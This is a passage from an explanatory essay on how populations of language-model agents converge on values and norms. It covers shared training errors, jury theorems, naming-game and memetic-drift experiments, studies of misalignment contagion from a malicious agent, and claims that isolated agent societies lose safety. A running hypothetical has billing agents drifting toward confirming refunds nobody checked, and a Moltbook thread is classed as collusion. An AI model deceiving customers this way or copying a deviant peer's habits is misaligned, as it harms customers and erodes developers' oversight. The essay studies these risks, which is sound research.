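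A company could word its questions the same way. "Which reply would the developers want here?" has wrong answers, unlike "Which reply do you prefer?"

However, agents that run on one model have all learned about the developers' intentions from the same training. Agent i's starting weight is

xᵢ = θ + c + eᵢ

where θ is the intended weight, c is the error that all the agents share, and eᵢ is the agent's individual error, which might come from its prompt, the cases it has handled or chance. When the agents average, they end at

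Σ vᵢxᵢ = θ + c + Σ vᵢeᵢ

because the influence weights add up to 1. As with the badly calibrated instruments, only the last term can shrink. No network and no set of influence weights can reduce c.

Suppose θ is 0.2, c is 0.15 and the individual errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column below shows what an observer would conclude from a typical group about the intended weight if they assumed no shared error.

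| Equally influential agents | Chance of ending within 0.05 of 0.2 | Chance of ending within 0.05 of 0.35 | Observer's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 38% | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| 4 | 2% | 68% | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| 16 | Below 0.01% | 95% | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| 100 | Practically zero | Over 99.99% | 0.33 to 0.37 |

With one agent, the observer can't yet rule out the intended weight. With sixteen, the observer confidently rules it out.

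Dietrich and Spiekermann find the same difficulty in jury theorems generally. Votes with a common cause are not independent, and the usual remedy is to consider only cases in which that cause is the same. But the voters may not be competent in those cases. In one of their examples, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security video. Jurors who have all seen the video may err independently, yet each is more likely to be wrong than right. For the billing agents, the common cause is their training. Given that training, their remaining errors are independent, but nothing guarantees that they centre on 0.2.

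A majority vote can still be reliable when voters share a common influence. Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that the presence of an opinion leader does not easily settle whether voters are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann report a formula by which the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right if voters who are right 70% of the time follow such a leader less than about 29% of the time.

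When agents average estimates on a scale, any shared error stays in the result, but in a vote between two options it matters only if it makes most agents choose wrongly. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability of a situation in which each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose each billing agent has a 70% chance of deciding correctly whether to look up a refund first when the customer is patient, but only a 30% chance when the customer is impatient, which is one case in five. A single agent is then right in 62% of all cases, a majority of eleven agents in 75%, and a majority of a very large group in 80%. With impatient customers, though, the majority of eleven is right only 8% of the time, and the majority of the very large group almost never.

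Mixing models helps to the extent that their errors differ. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten language models picked the better of two answers, a task closer to values than most benchmarks. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes held about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, so a company can't count on a second supplier for independence. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

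Averaging can therefore dilute a deviation that one billing agent has picked up, but not one that all of them acquired in training.

### Moral truths

Developers can be wrong about how to treat customers, so perhaps their intentions are the wrong thing for agents to track. If there are moral truths, agents might track those instead. Epistemic democrats make this claim about voters. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) trace it to the premise that some outcome is best whatever procedure the voters use, but they take no side on whether the claim is correct.

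Condorcet's theorem extends to votes among many options, where voters don't have to be right more than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the right option and 35% and 25% chances of choosing two wrong ones, the right option wins 41% of elections with 11 voters and 96.5% of elections with 1,001.

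This requirement seems modest, since language models have been trained on a great deal of human moral argument and may well do a little better than chance at recognising, say, that a false promise wrongs a customer. But when voters do worse than chance, the theorem works just as strongly in reverse. If 101 independent voters are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

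Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, doubts that voters meet even the modest requirement. If moral truths are the same everywhere and voters track them, different parliaments should reach much the same decisions. Yet some have legalised same-sex marriage, euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused. Schamberger accepts that circumstances can justify different laws, but doubts that they explain differences this large. He expects that if the members of the British parliament and the US Congress traded places for some years, each group would greatly change its new country's policies, even though the country's circumstances had not changed.

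This argument counts most against the claim that large groups are nearly infallible, which Dietrich and Spiekermann also reject. In the theorem they prefer, voters are competent on most problems and incompetent on some, and larger groups are more reliable but do not approach certainty. That theorem is compatible with a good deal of disagreement among parliaments.

Copies of one model would probably pass Schamberger's test for the wrong reason. They would probably agree on most moral questions whether or not there were any moral truths, so their agreement is poor evidence that they have found one.

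Schamberger also considers the view that the correct decision is the one the community's prevailing values recommend, or the one its majority favours. Representatives can learn a lot about both from opinion polls, but many vote according to their conscience or their party's line, so the result doesn't measure what the community thinks. Similarly, a deviant agent may know what the developers want and still aim at something else. These views also make it hard to criticise the majority. If the agents' own majority set the standard and nine out of twelve billing agents had drifted towards quick confirmations, those nine would be right by definition.

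### Consensus as a record of influence

In *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, Schwartzberg (2015) holds that democracies deal largely with questions whose answers aren't plausibly true or false. If this also applies to priorities, a group's final value reflects only its members' starting values and how much influence each member had. When a family agrees on a holiday destination, an observer may learn who tends to get their way, but not whether the destination is correct.

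On this view, the usual case against concentrated influence fails, because spreading influence improves accuracy by letting errors cancel, and without a target there are no errors. Arguments about influence would need other grounds, such as fairness or authority. List and Goodin describe procedural democrats, for whom an outcome is good because the right procedure produced it. For a company's agents, the right procedure might give most of the influence to whichever agent represents the company's policy. Suppose a hundred workers have drifted to 0.35 while their coordinator is still at the intended 0.2. If the coordinator has half the influence, as in the earlier example, the group ends at 0.275. With equal influence, it ends at 0.349.

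That comparison uses the intended weight as a standard, and nearly any complaint a company could make about its agents would do the same. Someone who believes there are no moral truths can also use that standard, but should not treat agreement among the agents as a reason to change it.

### Agreement as rational in itself

The philosopher Keith Lehrer defended consensus on grounds that don't depend on its being true. According to Kelly's (2006) summary of a 1976 paper, Lehrer claimed that people who share the same information and have even minimal respect for each other as judges cannot rationally go on disagreeing. Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed this into a general theory of consensus. In *Consensus and Philosophical Issues*, Lehrer and Wagner (1981) call politics and ethics the theory's most obvious applications.

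The mathematics is the same as DeGroot's, but each weight now stands for one person's respect for another's judgement. Suppose two managers respect each other, but one thinks the agents should put a weight of 0.2 on closing cases and the other thinks it should be 0.6. Each believes the other is usually right about such things but wrong about this one. They could resolve the tension by respecting each other less. If they aren't willing to do that, each should move towards the other, because staying put would amount to giving the other's judgement no weight. The same reasoning applies as long as they differ, so they continue until they agree.

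Critics have questioned most of these steps. A manager who has read every complaint carefully may respect a colleague who skimmed them and still have good reason not to move towards that colleague's opinion. It is also unclear why the managers should use the ordinary average (0.4 with equal weights) instead of the geometric mean (about 0.35), or why they should average more than once, since a second round may count the same opinions again. Lehrer and Wagner can answer that later rounds use different information, about who is good at recognising good judges, then who is good at recognising those people, and so on, but hardly anyone has opinions about the fourth or fifth step in this sequence.

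Robert Laddaga pointed out another problem in 1977. Averaging can lead people to agree that two events are related when each of them thought the events were unrelated. Suppose one manager thinks a database failure and a staff shortage are unrelated and gives each a 20% chance of happening tomorrow, so the chance of both is 4%. Another manager also thinks they are unrelated but gives each an 80% chance, so the chance of both is 64%. Averaging gives 50% for each event and 34% for both. If the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 25%, so the managers have agreed that the events tend to occur together.

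Several of these objections are weaker when people are reconciling preferences. Two flatmates who disagree about the heating have no correct temperature to estimate. Their weights can represent how much each cares about the other's comfort, and repeated averaging can represent a lasting wish to agree. If one gives 90% of the weight to their own preference while the other splits the weight equally, the first has five-sixths of the influence on the final temperature. That would be a bad way to estimate a fact, but it may be fair if the first flatmate is ill and feels the cold badly.

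This is probably the best case for repeated averaging of values, but it fits the billing agents poorly. A deviant agent that kept favoring quick confirmations would gain the same five-sixths of the influence, with no comparable need to justify it. The flatmates also have to live with the temperature they choose, whereas the customers who receive false confirmations, and the developers who answer for them, have no row in the agents' matrix of weights. Even if it were rational for the agents to agree, that would give these people no reason to accept the result.

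### What could correct a shared error

Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an argument that systematic error can't last, since people who learn that they are usually wrong can reverse their judgements. The agents could do so too, but they would need evidence from outside the group that they were wrong. Payoffs can provide that evidence. Golub and Jackson explain that one agent that persists with the best option can eventually lead everyone to it if agents can see one another's payoffs, but that if agents only talk, one agent with an almost perfectly accurate signal is generally not enough.

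Values have at least three possible sources of feedback. The first is a written policy, which works best if agents keep rereading it. In a group of 100 with equal influence, an agent that reads the policy once and then averages like the others contributes a hundredth of the result. If it rereads the policy before every round and never departs from it, DeGroot's model predicts that everyone will eventually adopt the policy.

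Agents with leanings of their own would stop short of that. Suppose that in every round, as well as averaging, each agent moves a fraction γ of the way to the intended weight θ and a fraction κ of the way to the weight b that the model favours. The group settles at

(κb + γθ) / (κ + γ)

If b is 0.35, θ is 0.2 and both fractions are 5%, the group settles at 0.275. If feedback is three times as strong, it settles at about 0.24. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding agents can't make up for weak feedback.

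The agents may also share an error in how they read the policy. If they all think that "resolve queries promptly" outweighs "be accurate", rereading the policy will only confirm their mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* finds that its models share errors, and concludes that greater reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources. When the question is about a value, grounding helps only if somebody checks how the agents interpret the source.

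People can do that checking, and a fairly small sample may be enough. Suppose 25 people who know the developers' aims independently estimate the intended weight, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Their average is accurate to within about 0.04, which is easily enough to detect an error of 0.15 shared by the agents. The developers can then apply one correction to every agent, which wouldn't work if each agent had drifted in its own direction. But people can share errors too, as customers may when they rate a confirmation before their refund is due.

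Evidence of harm, such as complaints from customers whose refunds never arrived, depends less on interpretation. But it comes late, and it can't determine how many misled customers are too many.

### Rules that do not lie on a scale

Golub and Jackson's results also cover lists of numbers, so agents could average the weights they give to honesty, speed and courtesy. But many values are rules, and there is no midpoint between "look up every refund before confirming it" and "confirm first, look it up later". Agents could follow each rule half the time, but that would be a third policy that nobody proposed.

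Averaging is particularly bad at preserving prohibitions. Suppose eleven agents never confirm a refund they haven't found, while a twelfth does so in 12% of cases. If they average these rates with equal weights, all twelve will do so in 1% of cases, and further averaging within the group can't bring the rate back to zero.

A vote would keep the prohibition intact, by eleven to one. List and Goodin's theorem covers votes among any number of rules, provided one of them is correct. The way the rules are described can also affect how well agents choose. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss David Estlund's example of a choice between a road bridge and a footbridge. If the options are instead a road bridge with two lanes, plants and no street lights, and any other bridge, voters may not recognise the first option as right even when it is, because anything so specific seems unlikely to be right. Dietrich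 and Spiekermann think this is a problem only when one option is much more specific than the other. That could easily happen with company rules, where a detailed procedure for database failures may compete with "handle it some other way".

Rankings create a further difficulty, which Condorcet also discovered. Suppose three agents rank their priorities as follows:

- Agent A: honesty, speed, courtesy
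- Agent B: speed, courtesy, honesty
- Agent C: courtesy, honesty, speed

Two of the three agents put honesty above speed, two put speed above courtesy, and two put courtesy above honesty. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each agent's ranking is consistent. If a coordinator holds a vote between two of the priorities and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. The coordinator can therefore choose the group's top priority by choosing the order of the votes.

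## What populations of agents settle on when no answer is correct

Some norms have no correct version. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but everyone benefits if all drivers use the same side. Researchers have studied how language-model agents settle such questions by giving them meaningless options, so that only the agents' leanings and interactions can determine the result. These experiments are the closest controlled case to a group converging on a norm.

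### The naming game

Most of these experiments use the naming game, which began as a model of how a population could develop a shared vocabulary. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, set out the classical rules:

1. Each agent keeps a list of words for the same object. All the lists start empty.
2. In each interaction, a random speaker picks a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and sends it to a random listener.
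3. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it.

Agents first collect many competing words, then discard them until one is left. The number of interactions this takes grows as N^1.5 for N agents, so a group four times as large needs eight times as many.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, replaced these rules with language models. In each interaction, two of 24 agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt described its last five interactions but never mentioned a wider group. Groups still settled on a single letter with each of four models. With three of the models, this took at most 15 rounds of 24 interactions each.

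Populations of agents often reach agreement, but not always. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models formed no convention, and every other model formed one at least twice as fast as the classical rules. De Nobili and colleagues had a model decide whether to accept each word. With Phi-3 14B at its least random setting, 150 agents still had about 30 words each after 175,000 interactions.

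### A preference that appears only with memory

Groups settled on some of the ten letters much more often than others, although the letters were interchangeable and should have been chosen equally often. Llama 3 and 3.1 agents favoured certain letters from the start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference when their memory was empty, yet their groups still favoured some letters.

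Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. Only the third figure is statistically distinguishable from an even split. The preference for M came from how agents reacted to their history. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents with more experience therefore played M more often, which led newer agents to play it too.

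Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge among unbiased individuals. The agents are unbiased when their memories are empty, but the asymmetry is in the model itself, and the researchers measured it by giving single agents different histories. A developer could test for it the same way before deploying a group.

The favoured letter was also harder to replace. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

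Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that one can't distinguish such results from models repeating what they have read about the naming game. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that to converge, agents have to adapt to the choices they encounter. An agent can know that the game ends in agreement without knowing which letter the others will choose. If every agent had memorised the same letter, they would have favoured it in their first encounter, but agents in the two-letter game showed no preference at that point. Familiarity with the game could still make agents more inclined to match each other's choices.

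### How an arbitrary choice becomes evidence

Even if agents treat the options exactly alike, chance can produce a winner. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains how with a minimal model, in which each agent has a probability of using each label. In every interaction:

1. The software picks a random speaker and a random listener.
2. The speaker draws a label at random according to its probabilities and sends it.
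3. The listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label.

Suppose the labels are "dog" and "cat", every agent starts at 50%, and α is 0.2. The first speaker happens to draw "cat", so the listener moves to 60% for "cat". The listener has treated a random draw as evidence, and when it speaks, it will probably say "cat" too and move someone else in the same direction. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads through a population by chance.

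If speakers could send their exact probabilities, the rule would be a form of DeGroot's averaging, and agents who all started at 50% would stay there. The randomness arises because a speaker instead sends a single label drawn from its probabilities. Sending m independent draws conveys those probabilities more accurately, so m measures the bandwidth of a message.

Each interaction moves the group's average by at most α/N, and random moves in opposite directions largely cancel. The number of interactions needed for consensus is therefore proportional to

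mN²/α²

Doubling the group size, N, or increasing the number of draws sent, m, from one to four makes consensus take four times as many interactions. Tanaka tested this on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which named an object using made-up labels and received no reward for matching. With both models, the time to consensus grew roughly as N². With GPT-4o, the early drift also shrank roughly as 1/m. These results support the scaling, but they don't confirm the absolute speed because Tanaka estimated α from the same runs.

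### When a slight preference beats chance

Now suppose all speakers slightly prefer one label, so that its odds of being drawn are e^h times what they would otherwise be. Chance pushes the group both ways, but the preference always pushes it the same way, so it matters more in a large group, where chance has less effect. Starting from an even split, the preferred label wins with a probability of about

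1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α))

Chance mostly determines which label wins in groups much smaller than α/(m|h|), where m is the number of draws per message, and the preference mostly determines it in much larger groups. For example, if α is 0.2 and h is 0.004, so that an otherwise undecided speaker draws the preferred label 50.1% of the time, the crossover comes at 50 agents with one draw per message and at 10 agents with five. The table shows how often the preferred label wins.

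| Agents | One draw per message | Five draws per message |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 69% |
| 24 | 62% | 92% |
| 100 | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 800 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A larger α speeds up agreement but makes a preference of the same strength less likely to decide the outcome, because each random draw has more effect. When Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between "dog" and "cat", the winner varied from run to run in groups of 8, but "cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

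A later version of the paper, *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adds a prompt about choosing a municipal budget plan, where several options are defensible. This choice is closer to a decision about values, although the plans had neutral codes for names.

### Why a small group may not predict a large one

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied group size directly. They recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups cheaply. The words came from pairs with social associations, and groups departed from their members' initial preferences in three ways:

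- *Amplification*: agents that already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on it more often than their initial preference would suggest.
- *Creation*: GPT-4o agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" favoured "African" as a group.
- *Reversal*: Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

Reversal is possible because an agent's first choice shows only how it chooses when its memory is empty. The classical naming game with biased agents produces amplification but not the other two effects.

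Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. The group size at which one word always won ranged from two agents, when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, when Qwen chose between "Black" and "White". Large Llama groups never settled on a word for two of the pairs.

Tanaka's formula correctly predicts that the favoured word wins more often in larger groups, but it overstates how quickly the effect grows. It implies that the log-odds of the favoured word winning rise in proportion to group size, so going from 3 agents to 100 should multiply them by about 33. In the GPT-4o figures, they increase by a factor of about 10. One likely reason is that these agents earn points for matching and remember several encounters, which Tanaka's model doesn't include.

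Even a predictable outcome can be hard to foresee from the preferences of single agents. When choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. The network rarely changed the winner in Passaro and colleagues' simulations. In one exception, with 100,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" always beat "he" when any two agents could meet, but "he" always won when each agent had four fixed contacts.

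### Following the majority in groups of 1,000

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that large groups of AI agents had agreed without being told to (e.g. Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The reports were based on *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, a study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia published in *Science Advances*. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the method in detail.

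Each agent started with one of two arbitrary letters, and the group began evenly split. In every step, one random agent read a list of everyone else's letters and said which one it wanted to support. It had no memory and no reward, and the prompt didn't ask it to agree with anyone. If m now stands for the first letter's share of supporters minus the second's, the chance of choosing the first letter was close to

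½[1 + tanh(βm)]

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. The formula is the same as in an Ising model where every agent is linked to every other and none has a built-in preference for either letter. No lasting majority forms if β is below 1. If β is somewhat above 1, most agents agree but a few keep picking the other letter. Even an agent facing a unanimous group picks the other letter with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is 1.8% when β is 2. At that rate, about one agent dissents in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. Full consensus among N agents therefore requires β to exceed roughly ½ ln N, or 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

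For most models, β also fell as groups grew, which limits how large a group can reach agreement. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still high enough for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The GPT-4 Turbo estimate is based on few runs, since the earlier version of the paper reports only one with 1,000 agents. More capable models could coordinate in larger groups, and all of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the limits are probably much higher for current models.

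These limits are compatible with the results of Flint and colleagues, whose largest groups mostly agreed, because an agent in the naming game remembers five encounters however large the group is. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had to read a list that grew with the group.

This study also can't show which option a group would prefer, because the software kept swapping the letters to remove any preference. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models favoured "yes" so strongly that swapping didn't remove the preference.

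### What happens to a weak value deviation

Suppose the developers want the billing agents to write once more before closing a case when a customer stops replying, but training has left the agents almost indifferent between writing again and closing the case. One agent starts closing such cases without writing again, and the others learn from what they see it do. If the agents had no preference at all, the probability in Tanaka's model that this habit takes over the group would equal the share of agents that start with it. The table extends the approximation to the slight preference used above, again with one draw per message.

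| Agents | No leaning | All lean slightly towards the habit | All lean slightly against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| 12 | 8.3% | 10% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.9% | Practically zero |

In a small group, the habit usually disappears but sometimes takes over by luck, and the leaning has little effect on the outcome. In a large group, the leaning accounts for most of the habit's chance of taking over. A 3.9% chance is still low, but the habit may arise more than once. If 50 agents pick it up one after another, the chance that it eventually takes over is about 86%. A large group that starts out evenly divided would adopt the favoured practice almost every time. A pilot with eight agents might therefore produce inconsistent results, while a deployment with 1,000 reliably adopts the wrong practice.

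### Arbitrary words and trained values

These calculations assume that agents are nearly indifferent between the options, as they are between two letters. But developers train models to care about honesty, so agents may not be indifferent when one option is dishonest. If an otherwise undecided agent chose the honest option 95% of the time, h would be about 2.9, and the crossover would come at less than one agent. Chance would then have little effect even in a pair. Drift should matter most for practices that training doesn't settle, such as when to close the case of a customer who has stopped replying. It should matter much less for telling a customer that a refund has arrived when nobody has checked.

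A strong leaning may not be enough if most of the group already opposes it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using political and social opinions instead of letters. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, not a departure from human values. They also ask the model to predict what "Player 1" will do, partly to avoid triggering its safety training, which an experiment on values would need to leave active.

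## What experiments show about value deviations spreading between agents

To show that a value deviation has spread through conversation, an experiment needs an agent that has the deviation, a second agent that lacked it before they talked, and a change in the second agent that outlasts the conversation. None of the conversation studies below has all three, though several have one or two. These studies ask models about harm, blame, cooperation and tradition. Training probably gives models stronger leanings on these topics than on letters or made-up words.

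### Groups that judge differently from their members

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models classic moral dilemmas in which someone can harm one person to benefit more people. The agents rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable the harm was. Some gave a single rating alone. Others discussed the dilemma for six rounds in pairs or threes running on the same model, with instructions to seek a consensus, and then each gave a private rating.

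Models rated direct harm, such as pushing the victim, as more acceptable in groups than alone. Pooled across models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in a group as alone. Gemma 3's ratings shifted most, and GPT-4.1's shifted significantly only in groups of three. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several, did not change significantly.

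No agent in these groups had deviant values to pass on, since all were copies of one model. Averaging can't easily explain the shift either. In one discussion printed in the study, two agents consider a parent forced by an enemy to choose which of two children to hand over. Their ratings started at 2 and 3 and both ended at 6, and one agent then privately wrote 7. Agents that only averaged would have stayed between 2 and 3. A shared leaning that grows as the agents talk fits better, but it might also grow in an agent that reconsiders alone, and the study has no control in which a single agent does so for six rounds.

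Human groups also become more utilitarian, and Keshmirian and colleagues investigated whether the causes are the same. Their answer is hard to use because they report that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but the estimates for five of the six models are in the opposite direction.

### Verdicts that depend on who speaks first

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used different models rather than copies of one model. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose the quarrels that most divided human commenters. The models had up to four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts, such as "not at fault" or "everyone at fault". They answered simultaneously in one protocol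 and took turns in the other.

| Model | Revised its first verdict when answering simultaneously | Odds of repeating its own last verdict multiply by | Odds of a verdict multiply by, for each earlier speaker in the round who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6–3.1% | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28–34% | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33–41% | 2.8 | 5.2 |

GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict once it had given one, but it readily followed another agent that spoke first. If it would otherwise choose a verdict 30% of the time, hearing one earlier speaker choose that verdict raises this to about 80%. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with about 40% in the reverse order. A researcher who used only one protocol would have judged GPT-4.1 either stubborn or compliant and mispredicted its behavior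 under the other.

The models' reasons converged along with their verdicts. Another language model labelled each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between the two sides' values rose by 30–60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, and by 6–17% in debates that never reached agreement. Claude and Gemini often took up the personal liberty values that GPT-4.1 had cited.

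The rise in overlap could come from values spreading or from the change of verdict alone. An agent that switches to "not at fault" needs reasons for its new verdict, and its opponent has already given some in the conversation, so the overlap would rise even if only the verdict had changed. Asking the agent to judge an unrelated quarrel afterwards would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the study did not do this.

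### Playing beside a malicious agent

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the billing team with its single deviant. Three agents played five rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. In each round, they sent one another a short message and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent. The default player's prompt described it only as a competitive game player. In the mixed games, it faced a benevolent player, prompted to value honesty and cooperation, and a malicious one, prompted to win by any means, lying if necessary.

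Before and after each game, the default player answered yes-or-no questionnaires about its character. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, across four antisocial traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, believing that the ends justify the means, and willingness to manipulate people).

| Model | Three default players | Default, benevolent and malicious players | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
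| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | 1.3 |

The last column comes closest to measuring contagion. Its values are large for Llama, moderate for DeepSeek and close to zero for the other two models. More than half of DeepSeek's change appeared even when no agent was malicious, so a competitive game was enough to produce that part.

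Perhaps the agents were staying in character. When Chang and colleagues repeated the default player's own prompt before every turn of the mixed games, reminding the agents that they were competitive players, Llama's Machiavellianism rose by 45 points instead of 36, and DeepSeek's by 38 instead of 25. Adding statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness, cut the rise to 4 points for Llama and removed it for DeepSeek.

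The agents also filled in the second questionnaire with the game still in their prompt. An agent that two opponents have just betrayed may give cynical answers about what works in this game, and answer quite differently in its next task.

### Values the agents never took on

The studies above each measured agents after one conversation or game. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) followed agents through about six conversations each, with a memory that summarised the earlier ones. They based 1,238 agents on real respondents to the World Values Survey and placed each on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Pairs from different cultures discussed subjects such as remote work and water limits for farmers. A language model then judged which values each agent had expressed.

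| Model | Agents that clearly expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations | Agents whose values later drifted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Agents that fail to express their assigned values from the start are easily mistaken for agents that drift later. Out of 1,000 GPT-4o agents, 558 would fail from the start and about 19 would drift later. A researcher who compared only the assigned values with the final ones would find between 539 and 577 mismatches, and might attribute all of them to agents influencing one another in conversation, even though most of these agents had never held their assigned values.

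Whether an agent expressed its assigned values at the start depended partly on how the prompt described the agent. In a smaller test with 82 agents, Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and left only the assigned values. The share of GPT-4o agents that expressed those values rose to 71%. Agents told to be persuasive were especially likely to fail to express their values, perhaps because they used whatever argument sounded best.

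The low drift figures may understate how much the agents changed. The baseline covers two whole conversations, so an agent that changed its mind halfway through the first one is counted as having failed from the start. The later measurement covers an agent's entire history, including those two conversations, which makes any change look smaller. Questioning the agents before they talked to anyone, as Chang and colleagues did, would have avoided the first problem.

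A company could make the same mistake with the billing agents. If it finds that half of them put closing cases ahead of honesty, it can't conclude that the habit spread between them unless it knows how they behaved before they interacted.

### Whether safety must erode in a closed society

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that a society of agents can't keep improving itself, stay isolated from humans and remain safe all at once. In their model, the agents produce N texts per round, a filter that depends only on the agents determines which kinds of text get through, and every agent retrains on the result. The distribution of texts that would meet human safety standards is π*, and the agents' parameters in round t are Θₜ. Isolation means that π* can affect round t+1 only through Θₜ.

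The first step of the argument uses a standard result called the data processing inequality:

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The agents' knowledge of the safety standard can't increase, just as a photocopy can't be sharper than the original. But it can stay the same, because the two sides of the inequality can be equal. For example, a group that got better at arithmetic without changing anything related to safety would satisfy the inequality and lose none of that knowledge.

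The second step is meant to show why something gets lost. If a safe behaviour has probability p in each text, it is missing from all N texts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 37% for a behaviour that appears on average once in N texts. Wang and colleagues assume that when a behaviour and everything similar to it are missing, retraining makes the behaviour rarer still. The agents then move further from π*, but only if part of the safe behaviour was already about as rare as once in N texts. The formal result therefore covers only what "typically" happens, which is weaker than the "always" in the paper's full title.

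The argument has other gaps. Samples can also miss rare unsafe behaviours, so the same process could remove those first. The measure of safety also counts a loss of variety as a loss of safety, so agents that answered every request with the same harmless sentence would be rated less safe as they moved away from π*.

The finding that an isolated group can't recover lost knowledge of human standards still holds. It agrees with the earlier result that agents who only average can't remove an error they all share.

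In the experiments, agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small model, went through 20 rounds of self-improvement. When they learned by answering questions they wrote for each other, the harmfulness of their replies to adversarial prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and they became less accurate on questions that invite common misconceptions. When they stored summaries of their discussions, their resistance to adversarial prompts fell more slowly, but their accuracy fell faster. The decline is real, but the model was already easy to misuse, and the experiments had no comparison group that received outside correction.

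### What other studies found on Moltbook

The rest of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum like Reddit that opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed society and describe selected threads, including one in which agents founded a lobster religion. They classify another thread as collusion, although the agents in it joked about a leaked key and advised its owner to replace it.

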